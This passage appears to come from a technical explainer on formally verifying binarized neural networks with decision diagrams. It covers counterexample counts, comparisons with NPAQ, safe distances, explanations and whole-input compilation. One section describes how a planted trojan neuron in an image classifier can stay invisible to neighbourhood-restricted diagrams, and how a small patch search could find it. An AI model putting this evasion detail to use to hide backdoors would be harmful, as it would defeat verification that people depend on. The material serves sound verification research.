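| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 7 s | 12 s | 238 s |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 17 s | 403 s | 11,058 s (9) |

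For most of the 100-input networks, allowing one more flip multiplied the time by about 20. The average times at r = 6 are too low, because they include only the successful runs and leave out the slowest cases.

Surprisingly, the networks with 784 inputs were easier than those with 100, but having more inputs doesn't itself make the problem easier. The 2023 paper includes three networks with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and different input sizes. At r = 4 on one core, the network with 100 inputs took 964 seconds on average. With 400 inputs, the average was 10,791 seconds and two of the ten cases timed out. With 784 inputs, it was 11,203 seconds and six timed out.

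Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer is probably the main factor. The 784-input networks in the 2021 test had narrow layers. A narrow layer has fewer possible output combinations, so the diagrams for the next block stay smaller. The number of layers matters less because the tool processes one block at a time.

Running time doesn't depend only on width, however. In the 2023 tests at r = 4, two 100-input networks with 50 neurons in the first hidden layer took 145 and 95 seconds. The 784-input network with four layers of 50 neurons took 74 seconds, although its neighbourhoods contain about 3,800 times as many inputs.

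One likely reason is that four flips affect fewer neurons when there are more inputs. If the inputs and weights were random, a neuron's weighted sum would typically be about 10 away from zero with 100 inputs and 28 with 784. Four flips move the sum by at most 8, so they could switch more than half of the first-layer neurons in the smaller network but less than a quarter in the larger one. Trained networks are not random, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

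BNNQuanalyst, the 2023 version of the tool, can split the work between processor cores, which somewhat extends the range of cases it can finish. With 39 parallel workers on a 20-core machine, the average time for the network with layers of 100 and 50 at r = 4 fell from 1,747 to 45 seconds. Across 12 networks at r = 5, the number of finished cases rose from 69 to 95 out of 120. For very small problems, coordinating the workers took longer than the calculation.

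### Counting counterexamples exactly

Counting the inputs that a finished diagram accepts takes one simple calculation per node. The end nodes have the values 1 and 0. Each node above them then gets the average of the values its two edges lead to. The value at the top is the share of all possible inputs that the diagram accepts.

In the class 0 diagram for the example, the x5 node has the value 1/2, the x4 node has 1/4, and so on up to 1/32 at the top. Multiplying 1/32 by the 32 possible inputs gives a count of 1. In the class 1 diagram, the part below x1 = 1 has the value 5/8 and the part below x1 = 0 has the value 5/16. Their average is 15/32, so the count is 15.

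The same calculation can produce a weighted count. If each bit of u flips with probability 0.1, each average gives a weight of 0.9 to the original bit and 0.1 to the flipped one. For the class 0 diagram, the result is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%, the probability that the flips produce the counterexample.

Exact counts also made it possible to check the estimates from NPAQ, the approximate counter that Baluta and colleagues built. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues ran both tools on 120 problems, covering four networks, ten images and radii from 2 to 4. BDD4BNN solved all of them and NPAQ solved 115. BDD4BNN was on average 5 to 1,340 times faster, depending on the network and radius.

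NPAQ's estimates were within the stated tolerance of a factor of 1.8 in 89 of 115 cases (77%), slightly below the promised 80%. The shortfall alone is weak evidence that NPAQ misses its target, because a success rate of exactly 80% would give 92 successes on average, with a standard deviation of about four.

The misses are more likely due to a mismatch in definitions than to bad luck. The 2021 paper defines counterexamples by the true class of u, while NPAQ uses the network's prediction. The counts differ whenever the network misclassifies u, as it did for 14 of the 40 combinations of network and image. In one set of ten images, the exact average was more than twice NPAQ's.

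The 2023 paper uses the network's own prediction for both tools and increases the number of images to 30. NPAQ answered 294 of 360 questions within eight hours each, and all its estimates were within 20% of the exact count. This result replaces the earlier one and suggests that NPAQ is much more accurate than its guarantee requires. The table gives averages for three networks with 100 inputs.

| Neurons per hidden layer | r | NPAQ's estimate | Exact count | NPAQ: time | Diagram: one core | Diagram: 39 workers |
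|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 887 | 882 | 317 s | 0.8 s | 1.2 s |
| 100 | 4 | 1,016,050 | 996,677 | 4,090 s | 707 s | 38 s |
| 50, 20 | 2 | 907 | 884 | 149 s | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 50, 20 | 4 | 1,127,424 | 1,093,783 | 2,102 s | 68 s | 4 s |
| 100, 50 | 2 | 688 | 673 | 478 s | 2.0 s | 1.9 s |
| 100, 50 | 4 | 898,528 | 869,715 | 5,197 s | 1,285 s | 44 s |

The last row covers the 28 images that NPAQ finished. Building the diagram took nearly all of the diagram method's time. In that row, counting with the finished diagrams took less than five seconds, even though they averaged 870,000 nodes.

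The advantage of diagrams shrinks as the radius grows. For the network with one layer of 100 neurons, going from r = 2 to r = 4 multiplied NPAQ's time by 13 and the single-core diagram time by almost 900, so the diagram method went from 400 times faster than NPAQ to about 6 times faster. At r = 6, the direct method failed on all ten images for a network of this shape in the 2021 test, so an approximate counter may be the better choice at larger radii. Since these comparisons, Yang and colleagues have built a faster SAT solver for BNNs that an approximate counter can use.

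On the 784-input network with four layers of 50, the diagram method, BNNQuanalyst, finished all 90 questions, 30 each at r = 2, 3 and 4. NPAQ finished 16 at r = 2, seven at r = 3 and three at r = 4. For the questions NPAQ also finished, BNNQuanalyst took about ten seconds on one core.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether turning NPAQ's formula into a diagram would give the same benefit, using an image of a 0 and four networks. None of the conversions finished within eight hours, even at r = 2. They also tried turning finished diagrams back into clauses and passing those to the approximate counter. For the network with layers of 50 and 20 at r = 4, the result had 68.6 million clauses, compared with about 602,000 in NPAQ's own formula, and the counter timed out. The speed therefore comes from building the diagram block by block, while the network's structure is still visible. A list of clauses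 describes the same function but makes it hard to see which values each layer can produce.

### Classes, safe distances and shared features

With one diagram per class, a program can also count how many inputs the network assigns to each wrong class, which is useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Zhang and colleagues call a network *t*-target-robust if it assigns no input in the region to class *t*. A network can fail the ordinary robustness test and still be target-robust for the class that would be the worst mistake.

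Their 100-input network with layers of 100 and 50 made uneven errors across digits. It classified most counterexamples near the image of a 0 as 2s, and most of those near the images of a 5 and a 9 as 4s. It classified no counterexample within two flips of the 9 as a 0, 1 or 2. The 784-input network with four layers of 50 classified every counterexample within four flips of the ten test images as a 3, 4 or 9.

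Diagrams also speed up the search for the maximal safe distance, the largest radius at which the share of counterexamples stays within a chosen limit. The search changes the radius by one flip at a time. To reduce the radius, the tool combines the existing class diagrams with the diagram of the smaller neighbourhood using "and", without going through the network again. To increase it, the tool builds diagrams only for the inputs at *exactly* the next distance and merges them with the old ones using "or".

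Zhang and colleagues ran this search on ten images for each of four networks. With a limit of zero, the maximal safe distance was 0 in 18 of the 30 searches on the three 100-input networks, so a single flip can change the class in those cases. The largest distance in the other 12 was 3. The 784-input network had distances from 1 to 6, and 6 may be where the researchers stopped the search.

Allowing 3% of the inputs to be counterexamples increased the distance in many cases. For an image of a 4 and the network with layers of 100 and 50, the distance rose from 0 to 2. An attacker could change the class of that image with one well-chosen flip, although few of the inputs within two flips are counterexamples.

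A program can also look for features that all counterexamples share, which Zhang and colleagues call essential features. For example, it can set x2 to 1 in the counterexample diagram. If no path then ends at 1, x2 is 0 in every counterexample. In the example network, the input (1,0,1,0,1) has class 1. Four of its five single-bit flips change the class, and x2 is 0 in all four counterexamples.

Every input within four flips of a 784-pixel image keeps at least 780 of its pixels, so the counterexamples will usually agree on most of the image whatever causes the error. The pixels that every counterexample has flipped are the most informative about the error.

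A prime-implicant explanation is a set of fixed bits that guarantees the class throughout the region, and from which no bit can be removed without losing that guarantee. In R(u, 2), fixing x2 = 1 is enough to guarantee class 1, because the only counterexample has x2 = 0. The earlier guarantee over all 32 inputs required fixing x1, x2 and x3, so a smaller region can have a much shorter explanation.

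For the 784-input network, Zhang and colleagues looked for such explanations in a region where only the top row of pixels could change. Around an image of a 0, no pixel in that row affected the answer. Around an image of a 1, they found values for some of the row's pixels that make the network answer 4, whatever the other pixels in the row are.

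## What does a compiled neighbourhood model say about inputs outside it?

Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem about their 2021 diagrams only for inputs in R(u, r). A program can still follow a diagram's edges to an end node for an input outside R(u, r), but what that node means depends on how the diagram was built.

### A learned diagram returns an unchecked class

In the five-input example, with u = (1,1,1,0,0) and r = 2, the simplified learner from the previous section ended with the rule "class 1 unless the input is (1,0,1,0,0)". The table compares this rule with the network on all 32 inputs.

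| Distance from u | Inputs | Class 1 in the network | Class 1 by the rule | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rule is right on all 16 inputs inside the neighbourhood and wrong on 15 of the 16 outside. The error rate outside is so high because this network has a symmetry. Flipping all five bits of an input reverses the truth value of every literal, so each hidden neuron changes its output and the class changes too. The 16 outside inputs are the 16 inside inputs with every bit flipped, and 15 of those have class 1. An image classifier need not have this symmetry, so its learned diagram could do better or worse outside.

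The learner could not detect the errors because its equivalence queries cover only the region. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 Boolean functions that agree with the network on R(u, 2), and all of them would pass the final query. Which one the learner outputs depends on its initial hypothesis and on the counterexamples the solver returns.

The neighbourhood of the 8 × 8 image of a 0 at r = 5 is robust, so the diagram learned for it has only one node and gives the same class to all 2⁶⁴ possible images, including every image of an 8.

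### A directly built diagram returns 0 for every class

The proof in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that a finished class diagram from the direct method contains exactly the inputs that are both in the region and assigned that class. An input outside the region is in none of the class diagrams, so they all return 0. Here, 0 means that the input is outside the region, not that the network assigns it some other class.

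The difference matters when someone negates a diagram. The class 1 diagram in the example contains 15 inputs. Its negation contains 17, which are the one counterexample and the 16 inputs outside the neighbourhood. Combining the negation with the diagram of R(u, 2) using "and" leaves only the counterexample.

On a 784-pixel image with r = 4, the same mistake gives a count of about 10²³⁶ instead of at most 15.7 billion, which is obviously wrong. The mistake is more dangerous in yes-or-no questions because it is harder to notice. If someone checks whether any input in a distant set has class 0 by intersecting that set with the class 0 diagram, the result is empty, which looks like a proof that there are none. But in the example, 15 of the 16 outside inputs have class 0.

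Zhang and colleagues count without negation by subtracting the size of the expected class's diagram from the size of the neighbourhood, which gives 16 − 15 = 1 here. They also have to build new diagrams when the radius grows, because combining the old class 0 diagram with R(u, 3) still gives one input, while the true count at that radius is 11.

The published pseudo-code contains errors that would affect a reimplementation. The 2021 version restricts each neuron's constraint to the region before linking it to the neuron's output variable. Followed literally, this keeps the inputs outside the region and sets all their hidden neurons to 0. In the example, all 16 outside inputs would then join the class 0 diagram, which would contain 17 inputs instead of one. The 2023 version links first and restricts afterwards, but it skips the restriction for a hidden block that has only one neuron. The published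 counts all fit inside their neighbourhoods, so the tool itself presumably applies the restriction correctly. Checking that the counts of all the class diagrams add up to the size of the region catches both errors.

### Networks that differ only outside the neighbourhood

A single neuron can detect that an input is outside the neighbourhood, as h1 does in the example for r = 2. For any u and r, such a neuron needs weights that match u and a threshold of n − r.

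Suppose two new networks have the same five inputs. The first always outputs class 1. The second has h1 as its only hidden neuron and outputs class 1 exactly when h1 fires. The networks agree on every input in R(u, 2) and disagree on every input outside it. Their class diagrams for R(u, 2) are identical, so no count, explanation or other query on those diagrams can distinguish them.

The same construction works for larger networks, at least if they allow a weight of 0, so that an extra neuron can pass its value forward without affecting the others. A designer can take any two-class network and add a detector for R(u, r) and a few neurons that reverse the answer whenever the detector is off. The new network gives the same answer as the old one throughout R(u, r) and the opposite answer everywhere else.

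Suppose an attacker adds a neuron that fires only when nine pixels in one corner are all white, and connects it so that the network classifies any image with this trigger as a 7. If that corner of u is black, every input in R(u, 8) has at least one black pixel there. The trigger neuron is therefore off throughout the neighbourhood, and the diagram is the same as for the clean network. At r = 9, one of roughly 3 × 10²⁰ inputs contains the trigger. A complete solver would have to find it, but random sampling almost certainly wouldn't, and the published diagrams for 784-pixel images stop at r = 6. A trojan learned in training may also react to part of its trigger, in which case a smaller radius could reveal it.

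The trojan counts by Baluta and colleagues cover all images that contain the trigger. These make up 2⁹⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, so the trigger fixes four pixels. If an image differs from the trigger in all four, its neighbourhood contains no triggered image at r = 3 and only one, out of 4,087,976 images, at r = 4. The trojan would therefore barely affect the robustness counts in the same paper.

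Counting over triggered images requires knowing the trigger, but someone who only suspects a small patch can still search for it with little computation. A 3 × 3 window has 676 positions on a 28 × 28 image and 512 possible patterns at each, so trying every pattern in every position takes at most 346,112 runs of the network. This search would find the nine-pixel trigger that a diagram for six flips misses.

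### What carries over to other inputs

If the network is robust on R(u, r) and x is d flips from u, with d ≤ r, then the network is also robust on R(x, r − d). By the triangle inequality, any input y within r − d flips of x is within (r − d) + d = r flips of u, so y and x both have the same class as u.

In the example, v = (1,1,1,0,1) is robust at radius 1. Each of its five neighbours therefore has a guarantee of radius 0, meaning only that it has the same class as v. No stronger guarantee is possible, because each neighbour has some single flip that changes its class.

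A robust verdict guarantees nothing about inputs more than r flips from u, but a counterexample limits the robustness of inputs at any distance. Suppose c is a counterexample s flips from u, and x is any input d flips from u. Since u and c have different classes, at least one of them has a different class from x, and both are within d + s flips of x. So x can't be robust at radius d + s. For example, if one flip changes the class of u, no input three flips from u can be robust at radius 4. The limit is too loose to be useful for distant inputs.

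If R(u, r) contains K counterexamples, then R(x, r − d) contains at most K inputs whose class differs from that of u. However, the share of counterexamples in R(u, r) is not an upper limit on the share in R(x, r − d). With 784 pixels and r = 4, for example, the radius-3 neighbourhood of an input one pixel away from u makes up only 0.51% of R(u, 4), so a network could misclassify every input in it while the share for u was 0.51%.

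### From certified test images to new images

Even verifying every image in the MNIST test set would cover almost none of the input space. At r = 4, the neighbourhoods of its 10,000 images contain at most 10,000 × 15.7 billion inputs, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, and fewer if they overlap. There are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, so the neighbourhoods cover at most about 10⁻²²² of them. At r = 100, this upper bound would still be only about 10⁻¹⁰³. The five-input example is misleading here because R(u, 2) alone covers half of its possible inputs.

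Boetius and Leue (2023) argue in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that local specifications leave an important gap, because they give no guarantee for inputs that aren't close to known ones and a network in use will very probably receive such inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen likewise write that local robustness "cannot generalize to unseen inputs", which is correct for any single verdict.

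The *share* of certified images in a fair sample does generalise, as an earlier section explained, and its margin of error is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that the network is robust at radius r around a new input. If m test inputs come independently from the same distribution as the new ones, Hoeffding's inequality says that the certified share of the sample differs from p by at most

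√(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The table gives this margin at 95% confidence for sample sizes that appear in the experiments on binarized networks, and for the full MNIST test set.

| Test images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 43 percentage points |
| 30 | 25 percentage points |
| 200 | 9.6 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 percentage points |

The formula doesn't include the number of input bits, so ten thousand neighbourhoods give an estimate within 1.4 percentage points even though they cover only a tiny fraction of the input space.

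The diagram experiments used much smaller samples. One 784-input network had no counterexample within six flips for eight of ten images. An exact binomial calculation, which is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality in this case, puts the share of new images without such a counterexample between 44% and 97%. The ten images included one of each digit, so they aren't quite a simple random sample. These experiments can show that a method works on a network, but they provide little evidence of how robust the network usually is.

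The bound also requires that the test images play no part in training or choosing the network. If the verifier runs out of time on an image, that image must count as uncertified, which makes the result a lower estimate. Dropping such images could bias the estimated share of certified images, because hard cases may differ from easy ones. Tests that use only correctly classified images, like those of Narodytska and colleagues, estimate the share among those images, not among all images.

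The simple bound is also unreliable when someone compares the results for several radii and reports the most impressive one. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, give a guarantee that allows this kind of selection. For each sampled input, they record the distance ρ to its nearest counterexample, which a local verifier supplies, and the network's confidence κ in its answer. The confidence comes from softmax, which turns the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

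For a chosen distance and confidence, an input fails if the network is at least that confident about it but a counterexample lies closer than the chosen distance. With a large enough sample, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for *every* such pair at once: if no sampled input fails, a new input fails with probability less than ε. The sample size s has to satisfy

s ≥ 2/(ε·ln 2) · (ln(1/δ) + 2·ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8)))

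For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 6,300 inputs. If the distance and confidence were fixed in advance, 299 inputs without a failure would be enough, so choosing them afterwards requires about 21 times as many verifications. As with Hoeffding's inequality, the required number of inputs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of input bits, although increasing either makes each verification slower.

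This guarantee bounds the probability that an input is both confidently classified and fragile. If the network is that confident about only 1% of inputs, this probability can't exceed 1% even if all of them are fragile, so the guarantee is uninformative. Blohm and colleagues therefore also use the sample to bound the share of confident inputs, and divide the first bound by this one to limit the failure rate among confident inputs. They also allow an attack to replace the verifier. An attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest counterexample but can't underestimate it, so the guarantee then covers only counterexamples the attack would find.

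A BNN can be less robust at an input where it is more confident, even though it takes a larger change in the scores to overturn a more confident answer. In the example, the confidence is 99.8% at u and 88% at v, but a single flip can change the class at u, while no single flip can at v.

All of this depends on new inputs coming from the same distribution as the sample. If the probability of every set of inputs differs by at most t between the two distributions, the certified share can fall by at most t, but t is rarely known. The assumption fails completely for triggered images. An ordinary test set contains none, so a network with a planted trigger can have the same certified share as a clean one. The assumption also fails when an attacker can choose the starting image, because the attacker will pick one that isn't certified.

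Izza and Marques-Silva also object that solvers treat every input in a neighbourhood as possible, whereas the sampling argument treats some as far more likely than others, and they see no clear way to combine the two. This mismatch is harmless for "robust" verdicts, because a proof that covers every input in R(u, r) also covers the likely ones, so the certified share is conservative. A "not robust" verdict, however, may depend on an image that would never occur. Izza and Marques-Silva consider avoiding the problem with a finite list of permitted inputs, but argue that anyone who knew all the inputs in advance would not need a learned classifier.

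### Explanations change with the radius

Fixing x2 = 1 guarantees class 1 throughout R(u, 2), as the previous section showed, but not outside it. Four of the 16 inputs with x2 = 1 have class 0. One of them, (0,1,0,1,0), is three flips from u.

Research on explaining predictions calls this kind of guarantee a distance-restricted explanation. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines it for any distance ε from the input, and *FAME* (2026) uses the same idea with a more general region. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) explains that the restriction gives up global validity so that ordinary robustness verifiers can compute the explanations, which makes the method practical for larger networks.

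The table shows the smallest sets of bits that explain class 1 at u as the radius grows.

| Radius | Bits to keep fixed | Inputs that match, of 32 | Matching inputs in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 32 | 16 |
| 1 or 2 | x2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | x2 and any two others | 4 | 0 |

At r = 5, the region is the whole input space, so the explanation has no distance restriction, as Izza and Marques-Silva note for any radius equal to the number of features. In this example, the explanations already hold everywhere at r = 3. An explanation that fixes k of n bits leaves n − k free, so every input that matches it is within n − k flips of u. If r is at least n − k, all those inputs are in the region and the explanation holds everywhere. For a 784-pixel image and r = 4, this condition requires the explanation to fix at least 780 pixels. An explanation that fixes fewer might still hold everywhere,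 but the region-restricted diagram isn't enough to tell.

A directly built diagram can also give misleading explanations when a software library computes its prime implicants, the minimal sets of fixed bits that guarantee an output of 1. The class 1 diagram outputs 1 only inside the region, so those bits must guarantee both that the input is in R(u, 2) and that it has class 1. The shortest such sets have three bits, for example x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, although x2 alone explains the class within the region. For a robust 784-pixel image at r = 4, the library would return sets of 780 pixels, but the correct explanation is empty because every input in the region has the same class.

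The longer sets hold over the whole input space, since every input in the class 1 diagram has class 1. But they mostly describe the neighbourhood, not the network's reasons for its answer. To get the explanations that Zhang and colleagues define, the query has to accept any input that is either in the class diagram or outside the region.

Some explanations from a restricted region still hold outside it. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction. At r = 2, the only one for u is {x2}. Increasing the radius to 3 adds four more, each made up of three features from x1, x3, x4 and x5, but {x2} remains valid because its counterexample still exists. With Hamming distance, a contrastive explanation also stays minimal as the radius grows, because the original neighbourhood already included every smaller set of flips.

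The jump in the table occurs because the bits that guarantee a class must include at least one bit from every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, flipping all the bits in the missed explanation could change the class. At r = 2, fixing x2 is enough. At r = 3, the fixed bits must also include at least one from every group of three among the other four, which takes two more bits.

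## Can the whole input space be compiled instead?

If a diagram agrees with the network on every input, the counts and explanations computed from it hold for the whole input space. It also gives the exact distance from any input to the nearest input of another class. Every BNN has such a diagram, but it may be far too large to build. Shi and colleagues compiled networks with 256 input pixels over all inputs, while the largest network that Zhang and colleagues could compile this way had 36 input pixels.

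### The distance from any input

Shi and colleagues take the distance calculation from *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), which compiles a different kind of classifier into decision diagrams. Suppose the input x has class 1. The end node 0 gets the value 0, and the end node 1 gets infinity, because no further flips remain that could change the class. Every other node gets the smaller of two numbers:

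- the value of the node that x's own bit leads to
- 1 plus the value of the node that the flipped bit leads to

The value at the top is the distance from x to the nearest input in class 0. For an input in class 0, the two end nodes swap values. The program visits each node once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the diagram.

In the five-input example, the class depends only on x2 and on how many of the other four bits differ from u = (1,1,1,0,0). If x2 is 1, the class is 1 unless exactly three differ. If x2 is 0, the class is 1 only if exactly one differs. A diagram that tests x2 first needs 13 nodes plus the two end nodes.

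For v = (1,1,1,0,1), one of the other four bits differs. Reaching class 0 takes two flips if x2 stays at 1. Flipping x2 to 0 leaves one more flip, which also makes two, so the distance is 2. For u, keeping x2 at 1 takes 3 flips and flipping it takes 1 in total, so the distance is 1.

The same calculation on a diagram built directly for R(u, r) is less informative. The class diagram returns 0 for every input outside the region, so if the network is robust inside the region, the result at u is r + 1, however far away the nearest counterexample is.

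### The average over every input

Shi and colleagues define a network's model robustness as the average of this distance over all 2ⁿ inputs. Calculating the distance separately for every input would take far too long, so their algorithm works on whole sets of inputs.

The algorithm starts with the set of all inputs in class 1. In each round, it keeps an input only if the input and all n of its single-flip neighbours are in the current set. The first round removes the inputs at distance 1 from class 0, the second removes those at distance 2, and so on. To compute a round, the algorithm conjoins two versions of the current diagram for each variable, one with the variable set to 1 and one with it set to 0. Conjoining the results for all the variables gives the next set without listing the inputs.

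In the example, 16 inputs have class 1. The first round removes 12 of them and leaves the four that differ from u only in x1, x3, x4 or x5. The second round removes those four. The distances add up to 12 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 20. A second run, on the negated diagram, gives another 20 for class 0, so the average over all 32 inputs is 40/32 = 1.25. The published pseudo-code returns the total without dividing by 2ⁿ. The number of rounds also gives the maximum robustness, the largest distance of any input, which is 2 here.

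Each round can make the diagram larger, and the whole sequence can take exponential time even if the starting diagram is small. Shi and colleagues prove that the average is hard to compute in general, since deciding whether its class 1 part reaches a given value is PP-hard. A typical problem in the class PP is to decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula, and PP contains NP.

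The proof takes a list of clauses f and adds a new variable t that must also be true. Every input that satisfies "f and t" is one flip from failing it, because flipping t is enough. The distances for class 1 therefore add up to the number of solutions of f, so anyone who could compute the average quickly could also count solutions quickly. The "or" and "and" neurons described earlier extend this result to BNNs that allow a weight of 0.

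Finding the distance from a single input is a coNP-type question, which a SAT solver can handle. Shi and colleagues conclude that solvers will scale better, while compilation and counting allow more kinds of analysis. However, the hardness result concerns only the exact average. A SAT solver could compute the distances from 10,000 random inputs. If no distance exceeds 27, then by Hoeffding's inequality their mean would be within about 0.35 of the true average with 95% confidence.

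### Networks with real-valued weights

The networks that Shi and colleagues compiled have binary inputs and neurons that output 0 or 1, but their weights are real numbers. They are therefore not BNNs in the sense used so far, although each still computes a Boolean function.

A real-weighted neuron can compute the same function as a binarized one. For example, one neuron in the paper outputs 1 when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52, which is equivalent to A + B + ¬C ≥ 2. But a neuron with n real weights may need a diagram with about 2^(n/2) nodes.

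Rounding a neuron's weights makes its compiled diagram smaller. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons with 256 inputs to tell 0s from 1s. One digit of precision in the weights gave about 97.8% accuracy and two digits gave 98.6%. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory.

Their main study avoided rounding by using convolutional networks, in which each neuron has few inputs. Each first-layer neuron takes a 3 × 3 patch of the image as input, and each second-layer neuron takes a 2 × 2 patch of the first layer's outputs. A final neuron classifies the image as one of two digits.

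They compiled these networks into sentential decision diagrams (SDDs). An SDD node can branch on a condition over several variables, whereas an OBDD node branches on only one. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* notes that any OBDD converts to an SDD in linear time, and that some functions have small SDDs but only exponentially large OBDDs.

### Two accurate networks with different distances

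The researchers took 16 × 16 pixel images of handwritten digits from the USPS dataset and converted them to black and white. They trained two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights to tell 1s from 2s.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average distance, all inputs | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum distance, all inputs | 27 | 13 |
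| Average distance, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |

The two networks' accuracy differs by only 1.25 percentage points, but their average distance over all inputs differs by a factor of more than three. Shi and colleagues prefer the first network because it should withstand attacks and noise better. Its average distance is also larger on the test images, but only by a factor of 1.7. They also show two test images, a 1 and a 2, that the second network classifies differently after a single flip. They suggest looking for such images in the training data too, since a very small distance can point to an unusual image or a weakness in the classifier.

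### Why random patterns give a different average

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as an average distance and notes that it depends on both the classifier and the distribution of inputs. The two averages in the table use the same networks with different distributions. There are about 10⁷⁷ black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, so even a billion real digits would not visibly change the average over all of them. Almost all of these images look like static, with about half their pixels white.

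This average can also be high just because a network gives nearly all random images the same class. A network that answers 1 for every image except an entirely white one could never recognise a 2, yet its average distance would be about 128, because a random image has about 128 black pixels. That is more than ten times the first network's average.

The first network's average implies a similar but milder imbalance. The filters never reach the last three rows or columns, so at most 13 × 13 = 169 pixels can affect the answer. For classes of given sizes, the average distance is largest when one class is a Hamming neighbourhood, so an equal split of all patterns between the two classes would give an average of at most about 5.7. An average of 11.77 requires at least about 95% of all patterns to be in the same class. Diochnos and colleagues similarly use the sizes of Hamming neighbourhoods to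 derive limits on robustness for any learning problem with uniformly random bits.

The larger average may therefore come partly from how the first network classifies static, which has little to do with reading digits. The average over test images is a better basis for choosing between the two networks. Computing it doesn't require a diagram for the whole input space, since a solver can find the distance for each test image separately. However, a finished diagram makes each distance very quick to compute.

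### Explanations that hold everywhere

Shi and colleagues also trained a network to tell 0s from 1s, with 98.74% accuracy, and compiled it into an SDD with 5,900 nodes. For one test image of a 0, the shortest explanation consists of three white pixels. If those three are white, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. The guarantee covers 2²⁵³ images, an eighth of the input space. The explanation for an image of a 1 consists of two white pixels in the centre and patches of black pixels on either side.

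Such guarantees make it easy to construct images that the network misclassifies. The researchers kept the three white pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0. They did the same in the other direction and got similar results with other pairs of digits.

A short explanation also limits the network's robustness. Turning the three pixels white takes at most three flips and changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, so every input classified as a 1 is at most three flips from a change of class. In general, if fixing k bits guarantees one class, every input in the other class is at most k flips from the border. The 1-versus-2 network has a maximum distance of 27, so every explanation for at least one of its classes must fix at least 27 pixels.

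The SDD can also show how each pixel influences the answer over all inputs. For most pixels in the 0-versus-1 network, turning the pixel white can change the answer in only one direction, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Some pixels near the middle have no effect because the final neuron's answer never depends on the filter that reads them. Finding unused inputs is NP-hard for neurons in general but takes linear time on an SDD.

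### What compilation costs

Zhang and colleagues first tried compiling the whole input space in 2021. Their tool, BDD4BNN, took 10,925 seconds (about three hours) on a network with 36 inputs and produced about 153 million nodes. It did not finish compiling a network with 64 inputs within eight hours.

The table gives the later results from *BNNQuanalyst* (2023). The last column estimates how long one core would take to run the network on every input, at the same rate as earlier of a million inputs per second.

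| Inputs | Neurons per hidden layer | Accuracy | Diagram: one core | Diagram: 39 workers | Nodes | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25, 20 | 14.9% | 1.2 s | 0.26 s | 16,834 | 0.07 s |
| 16 | 64, 32, 20 | 25.1% | 31 s | 0.96 s | 19,535 | 0.07 s |
| 25 | 25, 25, 20 | 33.7% | 425 s | 13 s | 5,071,376 | 34 s |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.1% | 10,947 s | 111 s | 153,448,311 | 19 hours |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | over 8 hours | over 8 hours | – | 580,000 years |

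On a single core, the diagram beats enumeration only at 36 inputs. None of the networks the tool could compile reads digits well enough to be useful, since the best is 33.7% accurate. BDD4BNN took about three seconds for the 64-input network at r = 6, but that neighbourhood contains only 83 million of the network's 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs.

Input propagation made the local diagrams feasible, but it helps much less here because most combinations of hidden values may be reachable when every input is allowed. On the 25-input and 36-input networks, tracking the reachable values only added work.

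The number of inputs alone doesn't explain the size of the compiled diagram, because Shi and colleagues needed only 1,298 nodes for a network with 256 inputs. Their networks chose between two classes instead of ten, and each first-layer neuron was connected to nine pixels, whereas those in the 36-input network were connected to all 36. SDD and OBDD nodes are also not directly comparable. Still, a difference of five orders of magnitude suggests that local connections make compilation much easier. Compiling a BNN with similarly small filters would be useful, but none of these experiments did so.

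### Growing the neighbourhood one shell at a time

The diagrams can also grow one shell at a time from a small radius towards the whole input space, as in BDD4BNN's search for the maximal safe distance. A shell is the set of inputs at *exactly* distance r from u, described by two cardinality constraints, "at most r flips" and "at least r flips". If the diagrams grew until r equalled the number of input bits, they would cover the whole input space.

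The search can stop earlier if the goal is only to find the nearest counterexample. In the example, the shell at distance 1 from v contains no counterexamples and the shell at distance 2 contains seven. The nearest counterexample is therefore at distance 2, which matches the calculation on the complete diagram, and the search has covered only 16 of the 32 inputs.

A search for the maximal safe distance is useful even if it doesn't finish. *BNNQuanalyst* reports that 73 of its 80 searches finished. One of the unfinished searches used an image of a 0 and a 784-input network, with a limit of zero. When it ran out of time after eight hours, the tool had already shown that the network was robust within six flips. Compiling the whole input space gives no such partial guarantee if it runs out of time.

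Searching shell by shell still takes a lot of computation at large radii, because most of the inputs in a neighbourhood are in its outermost shell. Each search also gives distances from only one starting image, so an average over test images requires a new search for each one. An image with no counterexample within the radii that can be searched contributes only a lower bound.
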